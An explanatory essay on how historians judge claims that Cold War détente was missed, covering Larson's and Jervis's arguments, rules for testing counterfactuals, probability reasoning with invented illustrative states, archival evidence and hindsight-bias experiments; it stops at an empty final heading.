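# How historians judge claims that a chance for Cold War détente was missed

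## What does it mean to say that a chance for peace was missed?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, each leading a bloc of allies, that dominated world politics from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The two governments never went to war with each other directly, but they built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, backed opposite sides in wars across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and kept Germany, which they had defeated together, divided for four decades.

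Almost from the start of the Cold War, people argued that it could have gone differently. They pointed to moments when one government made an approach that the other dismissed or never heard, or when a government could have made an approach but didn't. Historians call such a moment a missed opportunity. Some mean that the whole rivalry was avoidable. Others mean only that détente, a lasting reduction of tension between countries that remained rivals, could have come earlier.

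### How the wartime alliance came apart

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany as allies. At Yalta in February 1945 their leaders agreed to divide Germany into occupation zones, and the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, promised free elections in Poland. His army already held most of Eastern Europe, and over the next three years he put communist governments in power there. Harry Truman became American president in April 1945, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No other country had such weapons for the next four years.

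Stalin had not yet given up on working with the West. In China he sided at first with Chiang Kai-shek's government against Mao's Communists. The historian Sergey Radchenko explained in a lecture that Stalin did so because his treaty with China rested on the Yalta agreements, which made Soviet gains look legitimate. But his disputes with the West multiplied. In 1946 Stalin kept troops in northern Iran past the agreed date and pressed Turkey for bases. In March 1947 Truman asked Congress for money to defend Greece and Turkey against communism, and that summer Stalin forbade the East European governments to join the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe. The Czechoslovak Communists seized power in February 1948. In June Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, and for almost a year American and British aircraft supplied the city. During 1949 twelve Western states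 founded the NATO alliance, two German states came into being, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

### Three disputed moments

The earliest disputed opening came in the autumn of 1945, when Henry Stimson, the departing Secretary of War, urged Truman to approach Moscow directly about limiting the bomb. Truman instead took the matter to the United Nations, where talks on international control of atomic energy failed in 1946. Those who think a chance was lost believe the nuclear arms race might otherwise never have begun.

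On 10 March 1952 the Soviet government sent the United States, Britain and France the Stalin Note, offering a peace treaty with a reunited Germany that could have its own army but could not join an alliance against its former enemies. The Western governments answered that free elections had to come first, and the correspondence ended that September. If the offer was real, the Germans missed a chance to reunify 38 years before they did.

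Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and his successors changed course quickly. According to Mastny's *Promarněné příležitosti po Stalinově smrti?* ("Missed opportunities after Stalin's death?"), they ended the war in Korea, gave up claims to Turkish territory, restored relations with Greece and Israel, and sought a provisional government for all of Germany. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, wanted a summit, but Dwight Eisenhower, the new American president, held back. The supposed loss here is broader and vaguer than in 1952. The Journal of Cold War Studies' *The Cold War after Stalin's Death*, a notice of a book of essays on the period, describes it as a settlement that would have made the Cold War much less intense. Historians have variously judged Churchill's campaign brilliant and foolish, and Stanke (2006) praised Klaus Larres's study for accepting neither verdict.

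### What the definition requires

The political scientist Deborah Welch Larson's *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (1997) gives the most exact definition of a missed opportunity for agreement. There must have been at least one available outcome that both sides (here, Washington and Moscow) preferred, or would have preferred, to having no agreement.

A chance for peace was missed if there was a possible settlement that both sides would have preferred to continued rivalry. It is not enough that both wanted peace, since each may have wanted it on terms that the other liked less than continued rivalry. The settlement need not have been anybody's first choice, and nobody need have proposed it. It may even be one that the leaders never considered. Saying that a chance was missed therefore makes a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened if something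 in the past had been different. Historians need specific rules for testing such claims.

The preferences that count are also the ones leaders actually held, even if others would have served them better. In June 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, by then the Soviet leader, told a closed party meeting that short-sighted Soviet policies had driven Turkey and Iran into the arms of the Americans and the British. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, thought this almost certainly correct, but noted that Khrushchev never said whether the Soviet Union would have settled for less or should merely have pushed its neighbours less crudely. The case fits Larson's definition only if the Soviet Union was willing to settle for less. A government can act against its own interests without passing up any agreement it would have signed.

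### Mistrust, or nothing to miss

Larson attributes the failure to reach agreements to mistrust. She argued that states with compatible preferences often do not cooperate because policymakers misjudge the other side's motives. A leader who has already decided that the rival is hostile sees a concession as a trick and rejects it. The rival then concludes that the other side is the hostile one and is slower to make another offer. Domestic politics can add to this mistrust, since some leaders encourage fear of a foreign enemy to justify their rule. As remedies, Larson proposed either a series of small agreements, which let each side test the other's good faith at limited risk, or one-sided concessions sustained as part of a consistent policy. In her book *Anatomy of Mistrust*, she applied the theory to five possible turning points. The publisher's description goes as far as saying that the two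 sides' goals were "frequently complementary" and that an agreement should have been attainable.

Realists, who explain international politics by power and interest, answer that there was often no such X. Larson divided them into two groups, which she called hard-core and soft-core. Hard-core realists hold that states compete because their interests really conflict. Soft-core realists attribute the conflict to uncertainty in a world with no authority above the state, and they think cooperation is possible as long as each side reciprocates.

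Jervis is the most useful of the critics because he took her kind of explanation seriously. He asked whether the Cold War was a security dilemma, in which each state arms only to protect itself but frightens the other into arming too. If it was, fear made enemies of two sides that would have settled for safety, and better understanding could have helped. He concluded that this was at most part of the explanation. Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, and it is hard to see what would have made him feel safe short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe. In 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a veteran Soviet diplomat, privately told an American reporter that Western concessions would only bring further demands. A 1948 American policy statement made reducing Soviet power an aim. Jervis saw an underlying clash of social systems, neither of which could accept the other's lasting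 existence. He called this a "deep" security dilemma and wrote that in such a case there are no missed opportunities for radically improving relations.

Historians still dispute how far ideology drove Soviet leaders. Gaddis, in *The Cambridge History of the Cold War*, wrote that Stalin's first objective was to continue Lenin's effort to speed up history. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on Radchenko's *To Run the World* includes the contrasting view that ideology was mostly propaganda for geopolitical aims and was absent from decision memos. Anyone who accepts that view has less reason to believe in a clash of systems, but rival geopolitical aims can block an agreement just as well. Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, admitted that his own answer to whether the drive for security explained the Cold War had varied over the years.

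In his 2001 article he also concedes more to Larson than his conclusion suggests. He wrote that the outlines of a European arrangement both sides could tolerate already existed by the early 1950s, but that they took almost a quarter of a century to write it down and might have done so sooner with more understanding. He thought periodic détentes were possible all along, and ruled out only a true end to the Cold War while the Soviet Union remained what it was. The realist reply is therefore strong against the hope that good diplomacy could have dissolved the whole rivalry, but much weaker against claims that a bargain over one weapon or one country was possible, where it has to be argued case by case.

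### One sentence, four claims

Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous claims. In *The Lost Peace*, the historian Robert Dallek regretted that Truman did not press for a new summit with Stalin after the atomic bombing of Japan and invite him to join in banning such weapons. A reader might sum this up as "Truman missed a chance for peace in 1945 by not meeting Stalin about the bomb." That sentence could mean at least four more specific things.

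| The sentence made exact | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| If Truman had met Stalin about the bomb, the two would have agreed to ban it. | Signs that Stalin would have stopped his own bomb project on terms, including inspection, that Truman could accept |
| If Truman had met Stalin about the bomb, there would have been no Cold War. | All of the above, and reasons to think that a ban would also have eased the disputes over Germany, Eastern Europe and Iran |
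| Truman should have asked Stalin about a ban, whatever the answer would have been. | What Truman's government knew in 1945, what asking would have cost, and what it could have learned from a refusal |
| Truman should have explored a general settlement with Stalin, whatever the answer would have been. | The same kinds of evidence, over many more issues, and with allies whose own interests were at stake |

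The top two rows are agreement claims, meaning that a settlement was attainable and somebody lost it. The bottom two are failure-to-test claims, meaning that a government should have found out what its rival wanted but didn't. These are weaker, since they can be true even if the rival would have refused a settlement.

The claim that an agreement was lost depends on Soviet intentions, so historians who debate it want Soviet documents. The claim that Western governments failed to test whether agreement was possible depends mostly on Western records of what those governments knew and feared. Jervis found it hard to imagine any reasonable effort that would have persuaded Stalin to do without nuclear weapons. If he was right, there was no chance of agreeing on a ban, but Truman may still have been wrong not to ask. Some writers confuse the two claims, either by showing that nobody asked and concluding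 that an agreement was lost, or by showing that the answer would have been no and concluding that not asking was sensible.

People who make these claims also nearly always assume that a friendlier approach was needed. Jervis pointed out that a full study of missed opportunities would have to examine whether a tougher line could have brought a better result. Larson's definition allows for that possibility, since it doesn't specify how the two sides might have reached X.

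### Three links in an agreement claim

A claim that a chance for agreement was missed holds only if the decision-makers could have taken the approach, the rival would have agreed, and the agreement would have lasted and made things better. Larson's definition covers whether both sides were willing to agree, but not whether the agreement would have lasted.

A historian can be fairly confident of each link and still have a claim that is more likely false than true, because the claim needs every link to hold. Suppose each of the three links has a 70 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that the whole claim is true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent.

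A policy that looks obvious may not have been open to a president who had to win an election and keep allies. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, wrote that leaders who want an accommodation must convince the adversary that they are sincere, and perhaps that a deal is in its interest too. They must then negotiate terms and win support from allies and from the public at home. Failure at any of these steps can prevent an accommodation or make it short-lived. Lebow complained that many explanations based on the balance of power ignore these steps and assume that accommodation comes when interests require it.

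Larson and the realists disagree about whether the rival would have consented. This is also usually the hardest link to document, because the historian needs to know how the rival would have answered an offer it may never have received.

Eastern Europe shows how the last link can break even if the others hold. Franklin Roosevelt hoped for a loose Soviet sphere of influence there, with governments that did not threaten Moscow but kept some freedom, much as Finland later did. Jervis thought that both superpowers might have accepted this and that it might have softened much of the Cold War, but that it could not have lasted. Stalin tolerated almost no dissent, local populations were deeply hostile to the Soviet Union, and outside Finland the local parties were too weak to sustain a government that Moscow could accept without controlling it.

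A lasting agreement is not always an improvement. Jervis thinks both superpowers would have courted a united, neutral Germany, and that it would probably have wanted nuclear weapons. Columbia Magazine's *Book Review* of Dallek's book sets aside whether his alternatives would have been preferable and asks whether they were "even remotely possible" at the time.

### Could earlier leaders have done what Reagan and Gorbachev did?

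The question matters beyond academia because the Cold War did so much harm. Rosenberg, in *The unmaking of the cold war*, included in that harm vast sums of money and the deaths of millions of soldiers and civilians in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and elsewhere. A leader who could have prevented some of it bears some blame. Historians of the "orthodox" school blame Soviet expansion and those of the "revisionist" school blame American ambition, but both accounts imply that there was little chance to miss, because one side would have accepted nothing short of the other's submission. Larson's explanation, which is based on mistrust, spreads the blame more evenly, and Jervis remarked that a "no fault" account of this kind is politically attractive in itself.

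The answer also affects how to treat the next rival, because people who believe chances were missed have reason to make early offers, while those who believe there were none have reason to rely on patience and strength. Analysts have since asked the same question about Washington and Beijing, for example in War on the Rocks' *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*

The way the Cold War ended sharpened the argument. Between 1985 and 1991 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and the American presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush wound down a conflict that most people, including the historian Melvyn Leffler, had expected to outlast them. Leffler wondered whether other leaders might have done the same earlier. He studied five moments when officials in both capitals thought about easing the rivalry, beginning with Truman and Stalin, and described a story of lost opportunities.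 He found that the leaders often understood how much the rivalry was hurting their countries, but that fear, ideology, allies and domestic politics kept them in it.

Reeves, in *For the Soul of Mankind*, a review of Leffler's book of the same name, asked whether there were really any opportunities to lose if the leaders had as little choice as Leffler showed. Leffler's evidence about the pressure on leaders undercuts one of the three links, the claim that the approach was open to them. At a public discussion recorded in the Wilson Center's *For the Soul of Mankind*, the historian Robert Beisner asked whether Reagan and Gorbachev threw off the constraints that had held their predecessors, or whether the constraints themselves had changed by the 1980s. If the two men simply chose better, then Truman, Stalin or Eisenhower might have chosen better too. Jervis leaned against that view. He argued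 that the Cold War ended only after Gorbachev gave up the idea that world politics was a struggle between classes, which no Soviet leader before him had been willing to do.

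## How can a claim about something that never happened be tested?

Jervis's remark that the Cold War ended only after Gorbachev gave up the idea of class struggle implies that it would have continued under a more orthodox Soviet leader. In *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) explained how a historian might test this claim. Several other men could have become Soviet leader in 1985, among them Viktor Grishin, Grigory Romanov and Yegor Ligachev. A historian can infer what policies each would have followed from his career, his commitments and the state of the country he would have inherited. The evidence for such an inference is as real as any other evidence about Soviet politics, and it can be strong or weak.

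### Causes imply alternatives

In 1905 the German sociologist Max Weber argued that historians find out what caused an event by imagining that a supposed cause was missing. A historian who writes that mistrust prevented an agreement on the atomic bomb must therefore believe that less mistrust would have made an agreement more likely. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, noted an exception. Someone who claims only that a cause was sufficient for an outcome is not committed to any view of what would have happened without it, because something else might have produced the same result. The exception doesn't apply to people who regret a missed chance, since their regret only makes sense if a different choice would have changed the outcome.

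Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that, without experiments, researchers can test a claim about a cause in only two ways. They can look for other real cases in which the cause was absent, or imagine the same case without it. They need one of these methods because a single case provides too few degrees of freedom, which are the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one. With one Cold War and one suspected cause, that is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so researchers cannot draw an inference until they add cases, real or imagined. Real cases are not necessarily safer, because anyone who compares the Cold War with, say, the Anglo-German rivalry before 1914 has to make the counterfactual assumption that no other important cause would have changed along with the factor under study.

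Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, went further and argued that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree. Both connect a supposed cause to an outcome through a chain of reasoning, and historians rarely have a document that proves the connection in either case. He pointed out that Western faith in deterrence during the Cold War rested on the belief that the European powers could have stopped Hitler by standing firm in 1936 or 1938. That belief is a counterfactual, but historians have been able to search German records for the point after which nothing would have deterred him.

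### What the sceptics object to

Historians have speculated in this way since antiquity. Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in *Counterfactual thought experiments in world politics*, begin with Tacitus, who grieved over what the Roman general Germanicus might have achieved as emperor. Many modern historians reject the practice. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott called it "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history". E. H. Carr, the historian of Soviet Russia, thought it no better than a parlour game. In Levy's summary, Carr objected that the choice of turning point is arbitrary, that the story of what followed is speculation, and that historians invent whichever story suits the opinions they already hold. Richard Evans also made the last objection in *Altered Pasts* (2013), where he found wishful thinking throughout the genre.

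Oakeshott's objection is the most sweeping, and it rules out too much. If historians may never say what would have happened, they can say neither that a chance was missed nor that there was none. Jervis's opinion that no reasonable effort would have persuaded Stalin to do without nuclear weapons is as counterfactual as Dallek's regret that Truman didn't try.

Carr did not follow his own advice. He wrote that the study of history is a study of causes, and Lebow pointed out that he treated the Bolshevik Revolution as something Stalin had hijacked, which implies that socialism would have developed differently under someone else. Carr never argued for that alternative, so his readers had no reasoning to check.

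Evans has the better case, because people who say that a chance for peace was missed usually wish that somebody had taken it, and that wish can distort how they read the evidence. Still, some careful counterfactual studies have contradicted the hopeful view. Frank Harvey concluded that Al Gore, had he won the 2000 American election, would probably have gone to war in Iraq as George W. Bush did. The diplomatic historian Paul Schroeder concluded that avoiding the First World War would have required too many changes, each too difficult to make. But Lebow, who also studied the crisis of 1914, concluded that the war would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination at Sarajevo. Levy favours the method but concedes that, as Carr warned, scholars who believe in chance and scholars who believe in deep causes reach opposite answers about the same case. He therefore wants stricter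 rules.

### Six criteria and an unsent letter

In 1996, the psychologist Tetlock and the political scientist Belkin published the best-known set of rules for testing claims about events that never happened. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), the philosopher Virmajoki examined all six rules and disputed most of them.

An invented case shows how the rules work. Two states, Norland and Sudland, face each other across a strait. Norland's foreign minister drafts a letter offering to keep both navies out of the strait. His prime minister never sends it, and the two countries spend the next ten years building warships against each other. A historian later writes that if Norland had sent the letter, Sudland would have accepted the offer and the two countries would have avoided a naval race.

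For a claim to be clear, the historian must state exactly what changes (the antecedent) and what follows from it (the consequent). "If Norland had been friendlier, things would have gone better" is too vague, because a historian could fit almost any evidence to it. The claim about the unsent letter is better, but it leaves open whether the prime minister changed his mind or fell from power and a successor sent the letter. Sudland might have trusted one man and not the other. Levy makes the same point about the Sarajevo assassination. If a shot had missed the archduke and killed his wife, the consequences would have been different from those of no attempt at all. He also warns against too much detail, since every added detail makes the imagined world less likely.

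Cotenability requires the changed event to fit with everything else the argument assumes stayed the same. Suppose the historian argues that Sudland would have accepted because Norland's rapid shipbuilding frightened it. A Norland government ready to send the letter might well have slowed its shipbuilding first, giving Sudland less reason to accept. Lebow gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. It is reasonable to think that if Richard Nixon had won the presidency in 1960, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 instead of ordering a blockade as Kennedy did. But he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

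Virmajoki thinks this requirement is too strict. If a culture of 1,000 bacteria doubles every hour, it cannot contain 8,000 after two hours, but we can still work out that 8,000 would have become 16,000 an hour later. This reasoning works for a scientist studying how growth works, but not for a historian who blames Norland's prime minister. He deserves blame only if he could have sent the letter in the actual circumstances.

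Under the minimal-rewrite rule, historians change as few established facts as possible when they imagine an alternative. Sending a letter that already lay in a drawer changes only one decision, while making Sudland a democracy would change decades of its history. Levy applies the rule to the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been democratic. Whatever made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy.

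Lebow accepts the rule, but cares more about how realistic the changes are than how many there are. Several small, likely changes can make a better counterfactual than a single absurd one. Virmajoki adds that even a far-fetched change can help explain why something happened, and that the rule matters most when a historian wants to show that events could easily have gone differently. A historian who claims that a chance was missed is trying to show this, so the claim must satisfy the rule.

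The reasoning that connects the letter to the treaty must also agree with well-established theory about how states behave. An argument that Sudland would have trusted a friendly letter is weak, because an insincere rival can write friendly letters too. The argument would be stronger if the historian showed that Norland was offering to withdraw its own ships first. Lebow raised a serious doubt about this test. He wrote that the study of international relations has no generally accepted theories, so a historian can only say openly which theory the argument relies on. Virmajoki quotes Tetlock and Belkin's worry that each school of thought could keep its favourite set of counterfactuals. Larson's theory of mistrust and Jervis's account of a clash of social systems would give different answers about the same letter. Virmajoki is content to map the possible pasts that each theory allows. That is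 honest, but a reader who wants to know whether the chance was real is left with a separate answer for each theory.

Historians can start with how often something happened in similar cases. Suppose that forty states have received offers like Norland's from an armed rival, and that six accepted. (The countries and numbers are invented.) A historian who believes that Sudland would almost certainly have accepted then has to explain why its chances were so much higher than 15 per cent. The weakness of this method is that someone has to decide which cases belong among the forty. When Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined the data sets that political scientists had used to test deterrence, they found that ideology had influenced both which cases were included and the scoring of some as Western successes.

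The last criterion is projectability, which means that the reasoning behind a claim should yield further predictions. If Sudland would have accepted because it could not afford the ships, its treasury was probably fighting its admirals over money, and it was probably open to similar deals with other neighbours. Historians can check both predictions. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026) observes that few historians have considered making and testing explicit predictions, although they rely on expert judgement all the time. A Cold War historian could do this by writing down what they expect a closed file to contain before the archive opens it.

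Virmajoki objects that a failed prediction doesn't reveal which part of the reasoning was wrong. Sudland's treasury, for example, may have been desperate but too afraid of the admirals to put anything on paper. The same is true of any test, though, and a historian who needs one excuse after another has reason to doubt the claim. Lebow cites a more damaging finding by Richard Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller, that during the Cold War the theories of the Soviet Union as expansionist and as defensive were both too loose for any evidence to refute.

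Lebow's own list has eight criteria. It leaves out statistical regularities and projectability, and adds questions about what else would have had to be different for the change to happen, what else the change would have altered, and whether later events could have pushed history back onto its old course. For example, Sudland might sign the treaty, but its admirals might seize power a year later and send the fleet back into the strait. Lebow illustrates this last question with the Spanish Armada. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker thought that Spain could easily have conquered England in 1588, but that the English would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon. The criteria help to weed out bad counterfactuals, but Lebow did not claim that an argument which passes all eight is true. In his later article, he wrote that evidence can falsify a counterfactual but never validate it.

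### Must somebody at the time have thought of it?

Niall Ferguson proposed a simpler and stricter test in his introduction to *Virtual History*. He argued that historians should treat an alternative as plausible only if evidence from the period shows that people at the time considered it.

The rule is useful because it stops historians from crediting past leaders with ideas that occurred to people only later. The Western side of all three disputed Cold War cases easily meets it. Stimson urged Truman to approach the Soviets directly, the Western governments had the Soviet note on Germany to consider, and Churchill argued for a summit.

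But Ferguson's rule excludes much more than anachronism, including the accidents, illness, weather, oversight and impulsive decisions that Lebow listed. For example, a historian might ask what would have happened if Stalin had died six months earlier, while the powers were still exchanging notes about Germany. It is hard to think of a smaller change to history, but the rule would exclude the question because nobody in any government chose the date of his death.

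A worse fault of Ferguson's rule is that it confines historians to elites who left records, and to political systems in which leaders felt safe enough to write down their thoughts or share them with colleagues. American and British officials wrote memoranda about options they later rejected. Officials around Stalin had good reason to be more careful. A historian who followed the rule strictly would find many Western alternatives and few Soviet ones, and might conclude that the West missed most of the chances, when the real difference was in what officials had put on record.

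Ferguson had trouble following the rule himself. In *The Pity of War* he argued that a stronger German army might have averted the First World War, and relied on Erich Ludendorff's 1913 plan to add 300,000 men. Lebow replied that the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan, and that Ferguson had called increased military spending that year politically impossible.

Schroeder wanted historians to examine both the alternatives that contemporaries considered and the ones they failed to see. This fits Larson's definition, under which leaders need never have thought of the settlement they missed. It also lets historians fault a government for never having raised the question, which Ferguson's rule would not allow. Levy treats the matter as one of degree, since the closer leaders came to choosing differently, the less of the history has to be changed to imagine that they did. A documented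 alternative therefore makes it much easier to show that an approach was open to them. Without such a document, the historian still has to show that somebody with the information available at the time could have thought of the idea and acted on it, which is about as much of Ferguson's rule as is worth keeping.

### What three links at 70 per cent are worth

If a historian judges each of the three links 0.7 likely for Norland and Sudland, the claim that they missed an agreement has about a 34 per cent chance of being true. The chance falls as more links are added. Lebow tells a mock history in which Mozart lives to sixty-five, gives Europe an alternative to romanticism, and so prevents both world wars. If that history depends on five steps, each with even odds, it has a 3 per cent chance. With eight such steps, the chance is less than half of one per cent.

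Multiplying the links together is correct only if the later figures are conditional, meaning that each assumes the earlier links to have held. The historian needs the chance that Sudland would have agreed if Norland had made the offer, and the chance that the treaty would have lasted if Norland had offered it and Sudland had signed. With A, B and C for the three links, and a vertical bar for "given", the formula is:

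P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Levy illustrates the difference with the American election of 2000. The antecedent, that Gore became president, is very plausible because a few disputed ballots in Florida would have been enough. But that doesn't make it any more plausible that he would have stayed out of Iraq.

Ignoring the conditions can make a claim look weaker than it is. Suppose Sudland's ruler is equally likely to want peace or to want the strait. A peaceful ruler would sign a treaty with probability 0.9 and, having signed, keep it with probability 0.9. An aggressive ruler would sign with probability 0.5, to gain time, and then keep the treaty with probability 0.1. On average, the chance that the ruler signs is 0.7 and the chance that he would keep a treaty is 0.5. Multiplying these averages gives 0.35, but the correct probability that he signs and keeps the treaty is (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9)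 + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.43, because a ruler who signs is more likely to be the peaceful one.

The same mistake can also make a claim look stronger than it is. If Norland would have sent the letter only once it was losing the naval race, Sudland would by then have been ahead, and less willing to sign than its general attitude suggests.

Fearon's method asks whether something "would have (or might have)" occurred, and the two wordings require different probabilities. "Sudland might have made peace" is true if the chance was appreciable, as 34 per cent is, but "Sudland would have made peace" requires near certainty, or at least better than even odds. With three equally likely links, a historian must give each a probability of about 0.8 for the overall chance to pass 50 per cent, and about 0.97 for it to reach 90 per cent. Evidence about a rival's thinking is seldom good enough to support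 such estimates. Sceptics face the same difficulty when they write that the letter would have achieved nothing, because a one-in-three chance of peace is too high to justify that claim.

The rivalry may have been avoidable even if one chain of events leading to a settlement was improbable. Lebow warned that this kind of calculation has a conservative bias, because any particular alternative looks improbable once a historian spells out its steps. He therefore asked researchers to say whether they mean one specific outcome or any outcome of a certain kind. If any settlement that ended the naval race counts, other routes might have led to one, such as a meeting of admirals or mediation by a neighbour. Three independent routes, each with a 0.34 chance of success, would give about a 0.7 chance that at least one succeeds. Because all three would need the same ruler's consent, they would not be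 truly independent, and the true figure lies somewhere between 0.34 and 0.7.

How much the letter could have helped also depends on what would have happened without it. Sekhon argued that researchers should compare counterfactuals by their conditional probabilities. His example is Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign threats help to cause social revolutions, which Barbara Geddes had criticised. Geddes's data count against the claim if a threat must always bring a revolution, but support it if a threat only makes one more likely. In the same way, one rejected offer doesn't show that offers are useless. With the letter, Norland and Sudland had a 49 per cent chance of a lasting settlement (0.7 × 0.7). If they had a 10 per cent chance of reaching one anyway, the prime minister's silence reduced that chance by 39 percentage points.

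### Which documents reveal a rival's intentions?

Historians look in the rival's own files for evidence of whether it would have agreed, but these files record what its government meant to do in the circumstances it actually faced. Some kinds of source give better evidence than others of what it would have done in different circumstances. They are ordered below by how close the writer was to the decision and what the writer stood to gain by misleading the reader.

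| Source, most useful first | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Internal decision papers | The aims and limits the leaders set, including what their negotiators could concede | Private motives, or the response to an offer nobody foresaw |
| Working drafts | Which terms officials added, softened or struck out | Whether the leader noticed or cared |
| Records of talks with allies | What the government told people whose own position a deal would have affected | Whether it told them the truth, since it may have wanted to reassure or frighten them |
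| Intelligence reports | What the other side believed at the time, and sometimes the rival's own intercepted words | The rival's intentions, where the report contains only an analyst's inference |
| Memoirs | Conversations that nobody wrote down, and clues to where papers may be | What the author thought before knowing how things turned out |
| Public statements | The terms a government was ready to commit itself to openly | Whether it meant them |

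Instructions to negotiators are the most useful decision papers for testing a counterfactual because they state what a government would offer if the other side refused its first proposal. A paper allowing Sudland's ambassador to give up two naval bases would be stronger evidence than speeches about peace. Drafts are the next most useful because a concession removed between versions shows that someone considered it and someone else objected.

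Which evidence matters most depends on the claim. If the claim is only that Norland failed to test Sudland's intentions, the most important evidence is Norland's own intelligence reports, including the mistaken ones. A public offer can also be better evidence than a private memorandum if withdrawing the offer would have harmed the government that made it.

Historians may not find a motive even in a well-stocked archive. For a book on Cold War crises, Lebow and Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former American, Soviet, Israeli and Egyptian policymakers. They still had no hard evidence of why Kennedy and Khrushchev took some of their key decisions. Neither man would share his reasoning even with his closest advisers, and Khrushchev told various officials what they wanted to hear. An authentic record of what the Soviet leader said at the time could therefore still mislead.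 Historians can partly correct for this by comparing what he told different people, but that won't help if, as Lebow and Stein suspected, he was never clear himself about which of his goals mattered most.

Historians also argue from the absence of documents. This is sound only when the thing in question would probably have left papers that survived in files the historian has seen. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Sudland was planning to leave the strait. Such a plan would have needed orders to close bases, new postings for the crews and a budget, so there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that a real plan left papers in the naval files. If the historian searches those files and finds nothing, the remaining possibilities are a plan that left no papers there (0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1) and no plan at all (0.5). The probability of a plan therefore falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about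 17 per cent.

Now suppose historians want to know whether Sudland's ruler privately hoped for a settlement. A secretive ruler might leave a written trace of such a hope one time in ten, in which case finding none lowers the estimate only from 50 per cent to about 47. If the relevant files are still closed, the estimate should not change.

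## How does knowing the outcome distort the judgment?

A historian who estimates the chance of a settlement in 1945 or 1953 already knows that none came and that the Cold War lasted until 1991. This knowledge can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable or more probable once we know that it happened. Hindsight bias makes the long rivalry look inevitable, so claims that a chance was missed seem weaker than they are. But knowing the outcome can also make such claims seem stronger than they are, because historians know how much harm the Cold War did and may blame the people who failed to stop it.

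### The British and the Gurkhas

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes giving students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. It gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas were brave and fought on ground that suited them, but there were only about 12,000 of them, and the British commander had decided to deal with them once and for all.

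One group of twenty students read only the passage. Four other groups of twenty read the same passage with an extra sentence about how the war ended. Each of these four groups got a different ending. The British had won, so the other three endings were false. Fischhoff then asked all the students how probable each of the four endings had been, given the passage, with the figures adding up to 100 per cent.

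| Ending | Average estimate by students told no ending | Average estimate by students told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students rated the ending they had read as more likely than the uninformed group did. Fischhoff repeated the test with more students and with three other cases, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than the uninformed group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The 23-point rise for a British victory was the largest of the 24, so the usual effect is smaller.

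Students' beliefs about who won also affected which facts they considered important. The passage mentioned that British officers became cautious only after sharp defeats. Students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. A Cold War historian can make the same mistake by treating Stalin's threats as revealing and his conciliatory remarks as unimportant, because the threats fit what happened next.

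In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the ending but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 percentage points higher on average than uninformed students had. In a third, he asked students to guess how other people who didn't know the ending had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. This third task is close to what historians do when they reconstruct what Truman's advisers could have foreseen. The groups were small, though, and individual results varied a lot. In the second experiment, the effect for a British victory almost disappeared (29.8 per cent against 29.4), and Fischhoff could find no explanation except sampling error.

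### What people remember having predicted

Before President Richard Nixon visited Peking and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of fifteen possible results of one of the visits, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao or an American-Soviet agreement on a joint space programme. Some time after the visit, they asked the same students, without warning, to remember their estimates, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. The students also reported which events they believed had happened.

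About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened. The proportion was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months. For events they thought had not happened, only 57 per cent erred in the expected direction, remembering lower probabilities than they had given, which is barely more than chance. A settlement that was never reached is an event of this second kind, so the study is weaker evidence that people forget how likely they once thought a settlement was.

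The students had been surprised more often than they remembered. As far as they knew, about a tenth of the events they had given no chance of happening took place. But when Fischhoff and Beyth used the probabilities the students remembered giving, hardly any event rated below 30 per cent had occurred. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applied the finding to intelligence analysts, observing that they rarely appear very surprised by the events they follow. The finding is also a good reason to distrust a retired diplomat who recalls having known all along that Moscow would refuse, or that it would have agreed.

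### How large is the effect?

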